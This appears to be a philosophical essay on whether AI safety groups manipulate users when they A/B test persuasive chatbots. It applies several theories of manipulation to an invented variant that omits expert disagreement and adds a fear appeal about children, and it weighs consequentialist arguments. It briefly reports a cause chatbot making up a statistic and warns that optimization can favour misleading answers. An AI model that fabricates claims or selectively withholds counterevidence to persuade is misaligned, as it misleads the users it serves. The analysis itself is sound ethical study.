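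When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. It argued for strictness with only about half the participants, and their average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings in the neutral rounds barely changed on average. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them.

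The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The researchers don't report asking anyone whether the chatbot had been trying to change their mind. It is also unclear what people meant when they rated a chat about pets as convincing. The lasting effect is less certain than the immediate one. The chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The immediate shifts were larger than any such drift, but high ratings from the neutral rounds also fell over the next two weeks. Some of the lasting leniency may therefore not have come from the chatbot.

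Even if the participants noticed nothing, that wouldn't show that manipulation has to be hidden. Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, discusses a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip out of guilt. She can see exactly what he is doing. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) adds that defining manipulation as hidden influence makes it depend on the victim's alertness. Under that definition, a car dealer hasn't manipulated a buyer who sees through his flattery, and the obvious remedy for manipulation would be to train buyers rather than restrain dealers.

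### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account is about why the manipulator chose a particular method. On his definition, someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregard whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. His test is whether the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk discusses the reminders that the meditation app Headspace sends to its users. By his definition, they are manipulative if the designers would have sent them to keep people using the app even if they had revealed no reasons.

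A method reveals reasons, in Klenk's sense, if it helps a person do what they have reason to do because they recognize those reasons. Words, pictures and displays of emotion can all do this.

An influencer who is sure that good reasons exist can still manipulate people. A cafeteria manager may know that students have every reason to eat salad, but putting it at eye level doesn't show them any of those reasons, and Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, counts this as manipulation. Similarly, staff at an AI safety group may be right that everyone has reason to worry about AI, and may sincerely want people to worry for that reason, but they could still use a method that works whether or not it gets the reason across.

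Klenk has called this failure carelessness, negligence and, most recently, indifference. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) also extends the account to systems that may have no intentions. YouTube's recommendations, for example, serve to hold people's attention, and the aim of revealing reasons doesn't help explain which video comes next. The account therefore suits the testing loop, in which software may pick the winning argument before anyone has read it. Other accounts are hard to apply to an algorithm that tests variants and keeps whichever wins a candidate more votes, because the algorithm doesn't intend to trick anyone. To apply Klenk's account, we only need to know what the algorithm selects for.

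Klenk's account of manipulation is broad. A passerby who shouts "Duck!" would have shouted anything that made the other person duck in time, whether or not it conveyed a reason. The shout is manipulative by Klenk's test, though hardly anyone would call it that. Klenk accepts that many influences, including much of ordinary selling, will count as manipulative, but replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. He thinks it is wrong where the norms of the situation call for persuasion. This reply weakens the charge against shops and parents of small children more than the charge against a cause chatbot. The Fund promises rigorous arguments on its home page, so its visitors are entitled to expect persuasion.

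The table applies the five accounts to the invented variants.

| Account | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Not manipulative, since it works through argument | Manipulative if fear for their children keeps readers from weighing the argument |
| Trickery | Not manipulative if the group believes what it says | Manipulative if the group is trying to cause excessive fear or a false belief that experts agree |
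| Pressure | Not manipulative | Not manipulative unless the appeal becomes a guilt trip, such as a hint that good parents sign |
| Hidden influence | Not manipulative, unless secret testing counts as part of the influence | The appeal is in plain view, but readers may not notice that the disagreement is missing |
| Indifference | Depends on why the group chose it | Depends on why the group chose it |

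Which parts of B are suspect depends on the account. The appeal to children is suspect if manipulation subverts reason, but not if manipulation has to be hidden, because anyone can see the appeal. The reverse is true of the missing sentence, which doesn't overwhelm anyone's judgment but is hard to notice, although a chatbot user can at least ask what experts think. The remedy also depends on the account. Telling users how the group chose its message would remove much of the problem if the problem is hidden influence. But it wouldn't change the group's reasons for choosing the message, which are what matter to Klenk.

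### Good arguments used only because they work

Gorin describes a politician, Candidate Green, who cares only about cutting greenhouse gas emissions but knows she can't win on that issue. She learns from polling experts what voters care about, adopts the most popular position on everything except emissions, argues for those positions persuasively, and wins. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the right ones, so the voters who follow her arguments do what they have good reason to do. He still thinks she acted manipulatively, because she chose her platform strictly for its popularity and only as a way to carry out environmental policies that most of her voters oppose.

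Green's campaign combines two faults, though. She doesn't care whether her arguments are good, and she hides plans that her voters wouldn't like. Klenk describes another politician who has no such plans. He doesn't care about the environment but gives good arguments for protecting it because voters care. Klenk calls this manipulation too, but that is less obvious than in Green's case, since these voters get good arguments for a policy they want. Much of what seems wrong with Green's campaign may come from what she hides.

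Neither politician is much like the people who run a cause chatbot. The Fund's staff apparently believe what the chatbot argues for, and they work without pay to spread it. If they are indifferent to anything, it is to which of several arguments brings people to a conclusion that they themselves hold sincerely. A critic could still use Klenk's account against them, as follows:

1. An influence is manipulative if the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain why someone chose it.
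2. When a group keeps an argument because it converts people, the conversion rate explains the choice, and the aim of revealing reasons doesn't.
3. Therefore, every argument that a group keeps because it converts people is manipulative, even if it is sound.

The second step is too quick. Suppose a teacher tries two proofs of the same theorem on two classes and keeps the one that more students follow. She chooses it because it succeeds, but to her success means that students see why the theorem is true, so she is also choosing it because it reveals reasons. If she found out that the students had agreed only because she sounded more confident that day, she would go back to the other proof.

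A conversion is different, because people can sign a petition or change their rating on a scale without understanding anything. The critic's conclusion therefore holds for a group that would keep a winning argument no matter why it won, but not for one that would drop the argument on learning that something other than its stated reasons had persuaded people.

### Screening for soundness before testing

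A group could also reply that it tests only arguments it judges sound, and uses the conversion rate to choose among them. Users then get a sound argument because of the screening, and the conversion rate determines which one they get.

Klenk's test helps decide which explanation matters. Suppose the winning argument had revealed no reasons, say because it rested on a fallacy. A group with a working screen would have rejected it before the trial, so that group passes. A second group tests everything and happens to end up with the same sound argument. That group fails because it would have used the argument even if it had revealed no reasons.

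On Klenk's account, identical words can be manipulative when they come from one group and not when they come from another, because he defines what it is to act manipulatively. He says this doesn't settle what it is to be manipulated, and a user of either group's chatbot may learn just as much. The difference between the groups will show up in a later round, when the second adopts a fallacious variant that scores six points higher, which the first will never have tried.

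Screening has to cover the replies users read. A leaflet is published as approved, but a chatbot writes each reply afresh. Even if staff approve its instructions and all its background material, it may still make up a statistic, as the Fund's chatbot did for titotal. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk also requires that the method really does reveal reasons, so good intentions alone are not enough. Fact-checking every draft reply would apply at least part of the screen.

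Accuracy isn't enough, because an accurate argument can still be one that the group itself finds weak. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes conditions under which persuasion is not manipulative, and one of them would make a useful screen. As Noggle explains it, persuaders shouldn't offer anyone a reason that they themselves don't accept. This condition allows a chatbot to explain the same reason to a nurse and a programmer with different illustrations, but it rules out giving nurses an argument that nobody on the staff finds convincing just because it persuades nurses.

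Even with a strict screen, the score decides which of the messages that pass gets used, so a group can pass Klenk's test for a whole message while failing it for part of one. Suppose messages A and B both pass the screen because every sentence in each is true, and the group then replaces A with B because B converts more people. B's explanation of unintended goals still passes Klenk's test, since the group would not have used it if it had been unsound. But B leaves out A's sentence about expert disagreement, which the screen had allowed. Unless the group cut that sentence to make the main argument easier to follow, it is gone only because B scored higher. The test therefore has to cover each change separately, including deletions.

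A group's motive for having a screen also matters. Samin favors honest argument partly for a strategic reason, which is that he thinks his side would lose a contest in misleading claims. Gorin's man with the planned lie was also honest for strategic reasons. Klenk writes that manipulators may reveal reasons when it suits them but never pursue this as an end in itself, which suggests that a purely strategic screen wouldn't clear a group of manipulation. Yet he also says it isn't manipulative for a marketer to put up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits without caring about the aims of everyone who reads it.

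The best way to reconcile these remarks is to consider the message and the policy separately. A group that follows its screen won't use a message that reveals no reasons, whatever its motive for screening. But if that motive is purely strategic, the group may drop the screen once misleading arguments would serve it better. Samin also gives non-strategic reasons for honesty, so this is a risk to watch for rather than a finding about the Fund.

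Outsiders can look at which arguments a group has turned down, though they can't observe what it would have done in other circumstances. A group could keep a record of the arguments it refused to test and of those that tested well but were later withdrawn because they were wrong. If the group has never lost a conversion because of its screen, there is little evidence that the screen does anything. It would also help to have someone who doubts the cause judge some of the arguments, since people tend to be lenient with arguments for what they already believe.

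### When fear is a fitting response

The appeal to children in B needs a different screen, because an emotional appeal isn't sound or unsound in the way an argument is. A television advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election showed a small child counting flowers, followed by a nuclear explosion, to insinuate that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite it as an example of manipulation. Noggle points out that government anti-smoking campaigns also try to frighten people and that Churchill's wartime speeches stirred strong emotions, but it seems wrong to call either manipulative.

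On the trickery account, whether an appeal to emotion is manipulative depends on whether the emotion suits the situation. Fear suits a situation when the danger is real and the fear is in proportion to it. A parent who has thought of human extinction only in the abstract may not have taken in that it would include their own child. Pointing this out gives them no new information about AI, but it helps them see what is at stake for them. In Klenk's terms, it can reveal a reason, since he allows that people sometimes recognize reasons through their feelings.

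Fear takes the place of a reason when it alone persuades someone. Gorin's officials frightened the public so that people would not look closely at the law. A chatbot would do the same if it mentioned a user's children just as the user raised a good objection, and the user then dropped the objection unanswered. The same sentence about the children could be fair after an explanation that the user had followed and accepted.

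Dowding sets two conditions for emotional appeals, which Noggle also describes. The persuader must really feel the emotion, and the same thing must cause it in both the persuader and the audience. Noggle gives the example of a politician who fears immigration because immigrants may one day vote for the other party, but who makes voters fear it by describing immigrants as potential criminals. By this standard, the line in B would be honest from an employee who fears for her own children because of the arguments about AI, but not from a colleague who added it because parents respond to it.

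A chatbot has more trouble meeting these conditions than a person does. If it wrote "I worry about your children," it would be expressing a worry it may well not have. The Fund rejected an opening line about caring for the user's opinion because it would have been misleading, and the same reasoning applies here. If the people who built the chatbot are worried about their own children, it could truthfully say that instead. Dowding also asks persuaders to seek the truth together with their audience and to be willing to change their own minds, which is hard for a system with a fixed conclusion. But his conditions are meant to guarantee that persuasion isn't manipulative, so a chatbot that fails one of them isn't necessarily manipulating anyone.

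A group can also test how its appeal to children persuades people. It could show the appeal to some users with the explanation of how AI might acquire unintended goals, and to others without it. If the appeal converts just as many people without the explanation, the explanation probably isn't what persuades them. Some users may already know the argument, so the group would have to ask them about it first. But if people who have never heard the argument are just as ready to sign without it, their fear isn't a response to any reason the chatbot has given them.

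## True arguments that leave out counterevidence

Even without the appeal to children, variant B would still lack the sentence about expert disagreement. Hugh Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, gives this kind of omission a name. In his example, Anna and Bob are discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice and knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She accepts the facts but thinks Bob would draw the wrong conclusion from them, so she keeps them to herself and argues her case with other reasons, all of them sound. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions:

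1. Persuasive aim: the persuader is trying to convince a listener of a thesis.
2. Sincere thesis: the persuader believes that the thesis is true and rationally justifiable.
3. Misleading evidence: the persuader knows some accurate information that the listener might take as important evidence against the thesis.
4. Deliberate suppression: the persuader chooses not to mention it, out of concern that it could mislead the listener into rejecting the thesis.
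5. Innocent expectations: the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

A persuader who avoids one of these conditions may still be acting wrongly. For instance, someone who doesn't believe the thesis is just deceiving people.

Variant B clearly aims to persuade, and we can suppose that the staff sincerely believe what it argues. If their thesis is that AI will probably kill everyone, expert disagreement is strong evidence against it. Expert disagreement is weaker evidence against the thesis that the danger is serious enough to justify new laws, since governments also guard against unlikely disasters. But Breakey's condition depends only on what the listener might think, and some users, such as titotal, think the disagreement matters.

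Breakey doesn't require persuaders to recall every relevant fact, and he accepts that someone writing for a wide audience can't address every reader's particular concern. A group with a chatbot has less excuse than a leaflet writer, because it can see from its records which objections users raise most often. Breakey also thinks it isn't manipulative to leave out something the listener already knows, so B might manipulate a newcomer but not someone who follows the debate.

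### When a test removes the caveat

It is harder to say whether the suppression was deliberate. If the writer of B in the invented trial dropped the sentence because they guessed it put people off, the suppression was deliberate from the start. But the writer may only have wanted to make room for the line about children. In that case nobody set out to hide anything, and the group kept B because of a rule that compares conversion rates. If a language model had drafted the variants, there might be no writer whose motives we could ask about.

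An unintended omission is more like an honest mistake than a trick. Philosophers call a fallacy a sophism if the speaker uses it to deceive and a paralogism if the speaker commits it in good faith. Stevens (2024), in *Sophisms and contempt for autonomy*, argues that sophisms, unlike paralogisms, can do continuing moral harm. Listeners hear the same bad argument either way, so the difference must lie in how the speaker treats them.

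The group loses this excuse once it learns why B is more persuasive. Suppose it tests all four combinations of the two changes, finds that the missing sentence explains most of the gap, and keeps B. It is now deliberately withholding the sentence because it knows the sentence makes people less likely to agree, even though B's wording hasn't changed.

A group that never runs the larger test in order to preserve its innocence still knows that B lacks a true sentence that A included, and that its procedure favors whatever gets people to convert. Breakey's definition doesn't clearly cover this group, because it has no particular concern about that sentence. Klenk's account does cover the group, since on his view indifference is enough.

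The definition also excludes some behavior that is worse than Anna's. Anna withholds the facts because she thinks they would lead Bob into error. A group might withhold the caveat only because including it lowers the conversion rate, even though the group privately considers it a good reason for doubt.

Some omissions are innocent. Breakey lets persuaders prioritize the points they find most telling, and he wouldn't accuse Anna of manipulation if she skipped the facts only to keep red herrings out of a good discussion. Similarly, a group might cut the sentence because it left users confused about what the experts disagree on. If that was the real reason, the group would have cut it even without gaining conversions.

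### Why Breakey thinks it is wrong

Breakey gives three reasons why rational manipulation is wrong, all based on autonomy. One is that the listener hasn't consented to it. People want to decide using all the evidence they would consider relevant, and persuaders usually present themselves as frank and well informed because this makes them more convincing. Listeners agree to the conversation on those terms, and the persuader secretly breaks them.

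Thomas Mitchell's *A Too Intimate Internet* (2024) uses an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice to explain how true statements can mislead in this way. Listeners assume that a speaker will be as informative as the conversation requires. Suppose a driver asks the way to the station, and a passerby names a road that leads there without mentioning that one-way traffic prevents cars from reaching the station that way. The passerby's statement is true, but the driver now believes that the road will get them there. A reader of B may likewise assume that the chatbot would have mentioned any serious disagreement among experts.

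Breakey says that rational manipulation fails a "sunlight test" because it can't work with the listener's understanding and consent. B can't pass this test if the group has to tell users exactly what B leaves out. A notice saying "we don't mention that experts disagree, because fewer people sign when we do" would tell users that experts disagree. The group could instead give a general notice that the chatbot argues for one side and may leave out points against it. It could show this notice to users of both variants and see whether B still wins. If B's lead disappeared, that would suggest the lead had depended on users not knowing about the omissions.

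Breakey's second reason concerns epistemic autonomy, a person's standing as someone who can weigh reasons and reach their own conclusions. Anna treats Bob's reasoning as a defect to work around. Even if he ends up with a true belief, he doesn't know the case against it, so he may abandon it and stop trusting Anna when he comes across the missing facts. She also loses the chance to learn from his response. A group that cuts the caveat has a similar problem, because users who never hear about the disagreement are less likely to explain why it worries them.

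The third reason is personal autonomy, or people's right to run their own lives. Breakey argues that having better judgment doesn't entitle anyone to take over another person's decisions, and that choices based on a manipulated belief are less fully the person's own. This matters more if a user of B changes careers than if they sign a petition. He adds that people value thinking things through for themselves, not only as a way to get the right answer.

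This argument depends mostly on consent. If a user knows that the chatbot leaves out counterevidence and continues anyway, Breakey no longer calls the omission rational manipulation, even though the user has no more evidence than before.

### The advocate's role

A group might defend B by saying that everyone expects advocates to argue one side. Breakey accepts that expectations can matter. He describes four things that shape them: an explicit announcement, a role that calls for persuasion, an openly combative style, and expertise that makes some omissions predictable. For example, jurors know that the rules keep certain evidence from them, shoppers know that a salesperson's job is to sell, and people don't expect a science teacher to bring up conspiracy theories.

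It is less clear what people expect from a cause chatbot. Visitors to the Fund's site can easily see which side it is on, but they may not expect its chatbot to withhold important facts, especially since the Fund promises rigorous arguments and many people are used to asking chatbots for information. Breakey's closest comparison is with opinion writers, whose leanings may be obvious but who often discuss good arguments against their own position. He thinks these writers can still rationally manipulate readers, because readers have no compelling reason to expect an omission.

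A clear warning could provide that reason. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a warning that the AI had been instructed to persuade participants to agree or disagree with a particular question, "rather than provide a balanced view of the evidence."

The comparison with lawyers is weaker than it looks, because a court normally hears from the other side too. Breakey notes that professional exemptions from ordinary duties are public knowledge, often have a basis in law, and come with institutions to manage conflicts between duties. An advocacy group that exempts itself has none of these. If it wants to be as selective as a salesperson, it should let users treat its claims as a sales pitch and give up the extra persuasiveness of seeming impartial.

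### Room for another sentence

Breakey accepts lack of time as an excuse for leaving out counterevidence. A persuader with two minutes may cover only the most important points. The excuse gets weaker in a long discussion or a series of messages, because the persuader eventually has a chance to bring up the evidence. A chatbot that makes dozens of claims in a conversation has room to mention that experts disagree.

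An advocacy group has a better excuse for omitting counterevidence when a visitor leaves after one reply than when the conversation continues. The group could address both cases by having the chatbot mention the counterevidence within the first few replies, and always before it asks for a signature or a donation.

Advertisements have less space, but Mitchell doesn't accept brevity as an excuse when a campaign reaches the same people repeatedly. He imagines an honest politician who uses voter data to show each voter only the sound arguments most likely to convince them. The politician could have varied the arguments across these messages without taking up more of the voters' time. Instead, the voters miss part of the politician's own platform and wrongly think they know everything the politician stands for.

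Mitchell extends the point to charities looking for donors, and it also applies to chatbots that tailor their answers. Suppose a group wants strict limits on AI development, and its chatbot mentions this to everyone except programmers. Any programmers it persuaded would then be supporting a campaign without knowing its goal.

### When the omitted fact might mislead

A group might also say that the caveat would mislead people. When titotal brought up the experts who disagree, the reply was that most of them haven't studied the core arguments. If so, users who hear only that experts disagree may give the disagreement too much weight.

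The philosopher Stephen John makes a similar argument about climate science. As Breakey describes it, John thinks the public has an idealized picture of science, so people who learn how scientists actually work may come to doubt sound conclusions. John concludes that scientists may have good reason to hide some of the process. But he would also limit science communicators to claims that are well established by the standards of the relevant discipline, as Robin McKenna explains in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (2025). An AI safety group can't easily use John's argument to hide disagreement about the odds of extinction, because the disagreement suggests that no estimate of those odds is well established.

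Breakey's broader objection to John is that even if people have blind spots, a persuader can still engage with their reasoning where it works well and address their concerns. The chatbot could say that many experts disagree and explain why the group thinks they are wrong, so the user could judge that explanation too. McKenna adds the practical worry that people who distrust scientists often suspect them of hiding things, so discovering an omission can make the distrust worse.

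Still, withholding true evidence can help people reach the truth. Alvin Goldman defended this in 1991 as epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with people's inquiries for their own epistemic benefit, such as more accurate beliefs. *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (2025), by Hrishikesh Joshi, describes the rule that Goldman's examples challenge, which requires anyone who controls the evidence to share everything relevant that they can share with negligible effort or expense. Judges break this rule when they keep a defendant's past crimes from a jury that might give them too much weight.

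Goldman's example does little to justify variant B. Jurors know that the rules exclude some evidence, and Breakey thinks they would agree to this because they care above all about a just verdict. A judge is supposed to have no stake in the outcome, whereas the group wants the user to convert. If the group dropped the caveat only to raise its conversion rate, it wasn't acting for the user's epistemic benefit, even if the user's beliefs become more accurate.

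A group with better motives would still need to be very sure of itself. Joshi argues that withholding evidence on one question can distort people's reasoning about others, so a paternalist needs to be in an exceptionally strong epistemic position, and few people are. Suppose B leaves a user thinking that all experts consider extinction likely. The user might conclude that everyone who builds AI knows this and doesn't care, which is a false belief the group didn't mean to give them.

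Persuasion can be paternalistic even if it leaves nothing out. George Tsai argues that giving someone reasons may be paternalistic when the persuader distrusts that person's ability to recognize or weigh what bears on their own good. In one of his examples, which McKenna discusses, a father bombards his daughter with arguments for law school while she is considering graduate study in philosophy. The arguments may be good, but the pressure can keep her from thinking the choice through for herself.

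A chatbot doesn't have a father's influence, and people who type in their doubts have usually asked for a response. This matters if *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, is right that objectionable rational persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. But Tsai's point about distrust still applies to B. A group that cuts a true sentence because users might draw the wrong conclusion from it isn't following Samin's advice to presume the other person is smart.

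### Three duties

An advocacy chatbot may have separate duties to volunteer counterevidence, to answer truthfully when a user asks for it, and not to pose as neutral. It can fulfill one without fulfilling the others.

The duty to answer truthfully is the strictest. Breakey points out that even politicians and salespeople, whose roles call for persuasion, shouldn't lie. This duty also matters more for a chatbot than for a leaflet, because a reader of B who wonders what experts think can ask the chatbot. A truthful answer would undo much of the harm to that reader, but it wouldn't help people who never think to ask. Breakey answers the argument that listeners are responsible for their own beliefs by saying that the listener "doesn't know what he doesn't know."

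Testing could also make answers to direct questions less candid. If the group scores whole conversations by conversions, the highest-scoring version may mention in half a sentence that experts disagree and then move on. Breakey considers it suppression to mention evidence only in the fine print in order to hide it. A fact-checker would find nothing false in such an answer, and people may disagree about whether it misleads.

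*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied human and AI persuaders, some of whom argued for wrong answers. Judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. Misleading statements were also associated with more successful persuasion, even after the researchers controlled for the other features they had tagged. A testing loop might therefore favor misleading answers that reviewers fail to catch. The group could reduce this risk by writing its own answers to the most common questions about counterevidence and keeping those answers out of its A/B tests.

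A group can avoid posing as neutral, without giving up any of its arguments, by having its chatbot admit that it has a side. *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* distinguishes persuading from informing by the communicator's intention and by whether the message pushes in a particular direction. By this standard, a chatbot that tries to convince people of a danger is persuading them even if it states only facts. McKenna thinks it is clearly manipulative to give a heavily slanted selection of facts while claiming to present them without spin. Even when a chatbot admits that it has a side, users may still assume that it will mention anything important.

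The duty to volunteer counterevidence depends most on the circumstances. It is weak if the conversation is short, the user already knows the point, or the user has good reason to expect omissions. It is strong if the group has presented itself as a frank explainer, has room for the point, and knows that users would consider it relevant. The group can learn what users consider relevant from its own tests. If the four-variant test showed that mentioning expert disagreement lowered the conversion rate, that would most likely be because users thought the disagreement mattered. The group would then have a reason to mention the disagreement, even though the lower conversion rate would tempt it not to.

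## Consequentialist arguments for and against optimizing persuasion

A consequentialist could object to a duty to volunteer counterevidence. If mentioning expert disagreement loses the group supporters who would have helped prevent a catastrophe, then mentioning it does harm, even if it respects the reader's autonomy. To answer this objection on consequentialist grounds, we have to ask whether optimizing persuasion actually leads to the best results.

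### The case for optimizing

AIGSI and AISGF tell donors that their campaign is "literally the most effective way to spend money right now." They reason that superhumanly smart AI might kill everyone, that treaties and laws could prevent this, and that public concern makes it harder for AI companies to interfere. If they are right, convincing 34 percent of users instead of 28 percent matters a great deal. Choosing not to run a cheap test that could produce this gain would also have consequences.

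Small shifts in opinion can matter in politics. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017) that convincing 2 percent of people would have flipped three of the previous four American presidential elections.

Rivals will probably optimize anyway. According to AIGSI and AISGF, the AI industry has put hundreds of millions of dollars into fighting regulation through super PACs, which are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money. If those committees test their messages and the safety groups don't, the public will still hear optimized arguments, but only against regulation.

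The harm to each user also looks small. Someone who talks to variant B misses one sentence about experts, which they could get by asking. That loss seems to matter very little compared with even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

This is a serious argument, but it works equally well for anyone who believes the stakes are high, including people who sincerely think vaccines kill children. It also fits poorly with AIGSI and AISGF's other claim to donors, that their side wins whenever both sides present their arguments. If so, their chatbot can mention that experts disagree and still persuade people.

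### What it could cost

If the cause is mistaken, a more persuasive chatbot does more damage. Its converts may support bad laws, give money that would have done more good elsewhere, or change careers for nothing.

The group also risks losing trust if people learn how it chose its arguments. A former employee might publish the test results, or a journalist might notice that the chatbot has stopped mentioning expert disagreement. Users who feel misled may then doubt everything else the chatbot told them, including its sound arguments, and may also distrust other groups with the same message.

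After a correction, some people may end up further from the group's position than they started. This happened when Costello and colleagues corrected a chatbot's false claims in favor of conspiracy theories. In their first experiment, belief in the theories ended up about 6 points below where it had begun. Nearly all the theories were false, so a group that left out a caveat while arguing for a sound cause might lose less support.

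If every campaign optimizes its persuasion, people will face dense, one-sided arguments from all of them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to work out what matters most. People might sensibly respond by ignoring arguments they can't check, which would be worst for groups with a real danger to report.

### A worked calculation

The invented test can show how these considerations weigh against each other. B wins 60 more converts than A per 1,000 users. Count a convert as +1 if the cause is right and −1 if it is wrong, and suppose there is an 80 percent chance that it is right. A convert is then worth 0.6 on average, so the extra converts are worth 36. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone exposes how the group chose B, and that exposure would do 400 units of damage. The expected cost is 40, which makes B slightly worse than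 A:

60 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.1 × 400 = 36 − 40 = −4

The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Value of extra converts | Expected cost of exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 40 | −4 |
| 70% chance that the cause is right | 24 | 40 | −16 |
| 90% chance that the cause is right | 48 | 40 | +8 |
| Cause certainly right | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| 20 extra converts | 12 | 40 | −28 |
| 100 extra converts | 60 | 40 | +20 |
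| 5% chance of exposure | 36 | 20 | +16 |
| 20% chance of exposure | 36 | 80 | −44 |
| Exposure costs 200 | 36 | 20 | +16 |
| Exposure costs 800 | 36 | 80 | −44 |

The starting total is so close to zero that a small change to any figure can flip its sign. The total favors B if the chance that the cause is right is above about 83 percent, if B wins at least 67 extra converts, if the chance of exposure is below 9 percent, or if the harm from exposure is below 360. The A/B test doesn't settle the sign either, because its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2 to 10 points, or 20 to 100 extra converts, and the total is negative at the low end and positive at the high end.

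Over a wider range of figures, the chance of exposure determines whether B's expected value is positive or negative. Even if the group is certainly right, 60 converts can't be worth more than 60. If the chance of exposure is above 15 percent, the expected loss is greater than 60, and using B is a mistake. If exposure were impossible, B would be worth using for any group whose cause was more likely right than wrong.

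If a convert who helps to prevent extinction is worth far more than +1, as an advocate may argue, then losing a supporter is also far worse. Suppose the only damage from exposure is lost supporters. B gains 60 and has a 10 percent chance of losing some larger number, so it comes out ahead if that number is below 600. Valuing each supporter more highly makes the decision more important but doesn't change that threshold.

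High stakes outweigh harms that don't grow with them, such as misinforming a user. A group that thinks everyone's life is in danger could therefore justify almost any treatment of its users that didn't lose it support. For people who care about autonomy, this is the most worrying feature of the consequentialist argument.

The result also depends on the number of users. With 10,000 users, the extra converts are worth 360. If the chance of exposure and the harm from it stayed the same, the total would be +320. If each additional 1,000 users brought its own 10 percent chance of exposure, the overall chance would be about 65 percent and the total about +100. But a group with ten times as many users probably has more trust to lose. If exposure also did ten times as much harm, the total would be about −2,245.

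### Firm rules instead of calculations

Critics often accuse consequentialists of ignoring indirect effects like these. *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* gives the example of a doctor who kills one patient and uses her organs to save two others. The doctor has saved one more life than he took, but has also endangered everyone's trust in medicine. A naive consequentialist counts only the immediate effects.

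The calculation above avoids this naivety by including the damage from exposure, but it is weak because the people who supply the figures are the people who want more converts. Suppose they put the chance that they are right at 85 percent instead of 80, the chance of exposure at 8 percent instead of 10, and the damage from exposure at 350 instead of 400. Nobody in the office would find these figures outrageous, but together they change the result from −4 to +14. With a firm rule against cutting relevant caveats to win converts, the group doesn't have to rely on estimates it is badly placed to make. The group will sometimes lose converts for no benefit by following the rule, but a consequentialist can accept that if the rule produces better results over many decisions.

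Groups also tend to notice their own losses more than other people's. Suppose 100 of the 400 units of damage would fall on the group itself and 300 on other organizations with the same message. A group that counted only its own losses would value B at 36 − 10 = +26 and use it. If every group reasoned this way, each would harm the movement while believing it had helped.

Rule consequentialists judge an act by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. They would ask what would happen if advocacy groups generally dropped a caveat whenever a test favored dropping it. The 80 percent figure doesn't apply here, because many advocacy groups contradict each other and can't all be right. If the groups that adopted the practice were right only half the time, their extra converts would bring no net benefit on average, and the public would still bear the practice's harms.

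### Integrity when nobody is looking

Simple consequentialist reasoning often seems to favor tricking people for the greater good, as Hoffman notes in *Taking integrity literally*. He was responding to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had proposed a way to avoid this without giving up consequentialism. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano (2016) says that he chooses the action whose consequences he likes best, but imagines that choosing an action causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who would choose it. If he is tempted to break a promise, for instance, he considers the consequences of the other person having known all along that he would break it.

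It is odd for Christiano to decide as though others could see his decision coming, because a decision can't change what people knew before he made it. He responds that people do form expectations of him, from sources such as his past behavior, his reputation, their experience with similar people and their reading of his character. Each of these gives him some reason to decide this way. He thinks that together they support roughly the same choices he would make if he imagined that people knew in advance.

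To apply this to B, the group would imagine that every user knows the group cuts caveats that lower the conversion rate. B would lose some of its lead, since users would ask about the experts or discount what they read. They might also distrust A, because a group with that policy could have cut other things from it. This resembles Breakey's sunlight test, except that Breakey cares about the user's consent and Christiano about results.

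A group might lower its chance of exposure by keeping its methods secret, but Christiano argues that exposure would then do more harm to its reputation. He compares bad behavior that people have a 50 percent chance of detecting with bad behavior they have a 5 percent chance of detecting, and argues that they will change their opinion of the offender about ten times as much in the second case. They need a larger penalty to deter what they rarely catch, and each discovery is a bigger share of their evidence about what people do when they expect to get away with it. In the invented example, if better secrecy cut the chance of exposure from 10 percent to 1 percent but made exposure ten times as damaging, the expected loss would still be 40.

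Christiano doesn't propose complete honesty, and says he would probably lie if refusing to answer would reveal something he wanted to keep private. He thinks an absolute rule about keeping one's word is too demanding in one way, because the people who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any, and too weak in another, because someone bound only by the literal content of their words isn't much more useful as an ally than someone with no scruples. The second objection applies to a chatbot that says only true things but leaves out whatever lowers the conversion rate.

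*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* questions whether even Christiano's policy would earn enough trust. We tend to trust people who abhor lying more than people who avoid it to protect their reputation, and we trust organizations more if they seem to avoid bad behavior because it is wrong rather than because it would look bad. If so, a group gets the full benefit of honesty only if it would be honest without that benefit. Consequentialists would then have a reason to become people who don't weigh the consequences of lying at all.

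### Secret morality

In a passage from *The Methods of Ethics* that appears in *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argues that, on utilitarian principles, it may be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, and to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. He admits that this is paradoxical and that ordinary people reject it. He thinks there are good utilitarian reasons for them to go on rejecting it, so he concludes that utilitarians should keep this opinion about secrecy comparatively secret.

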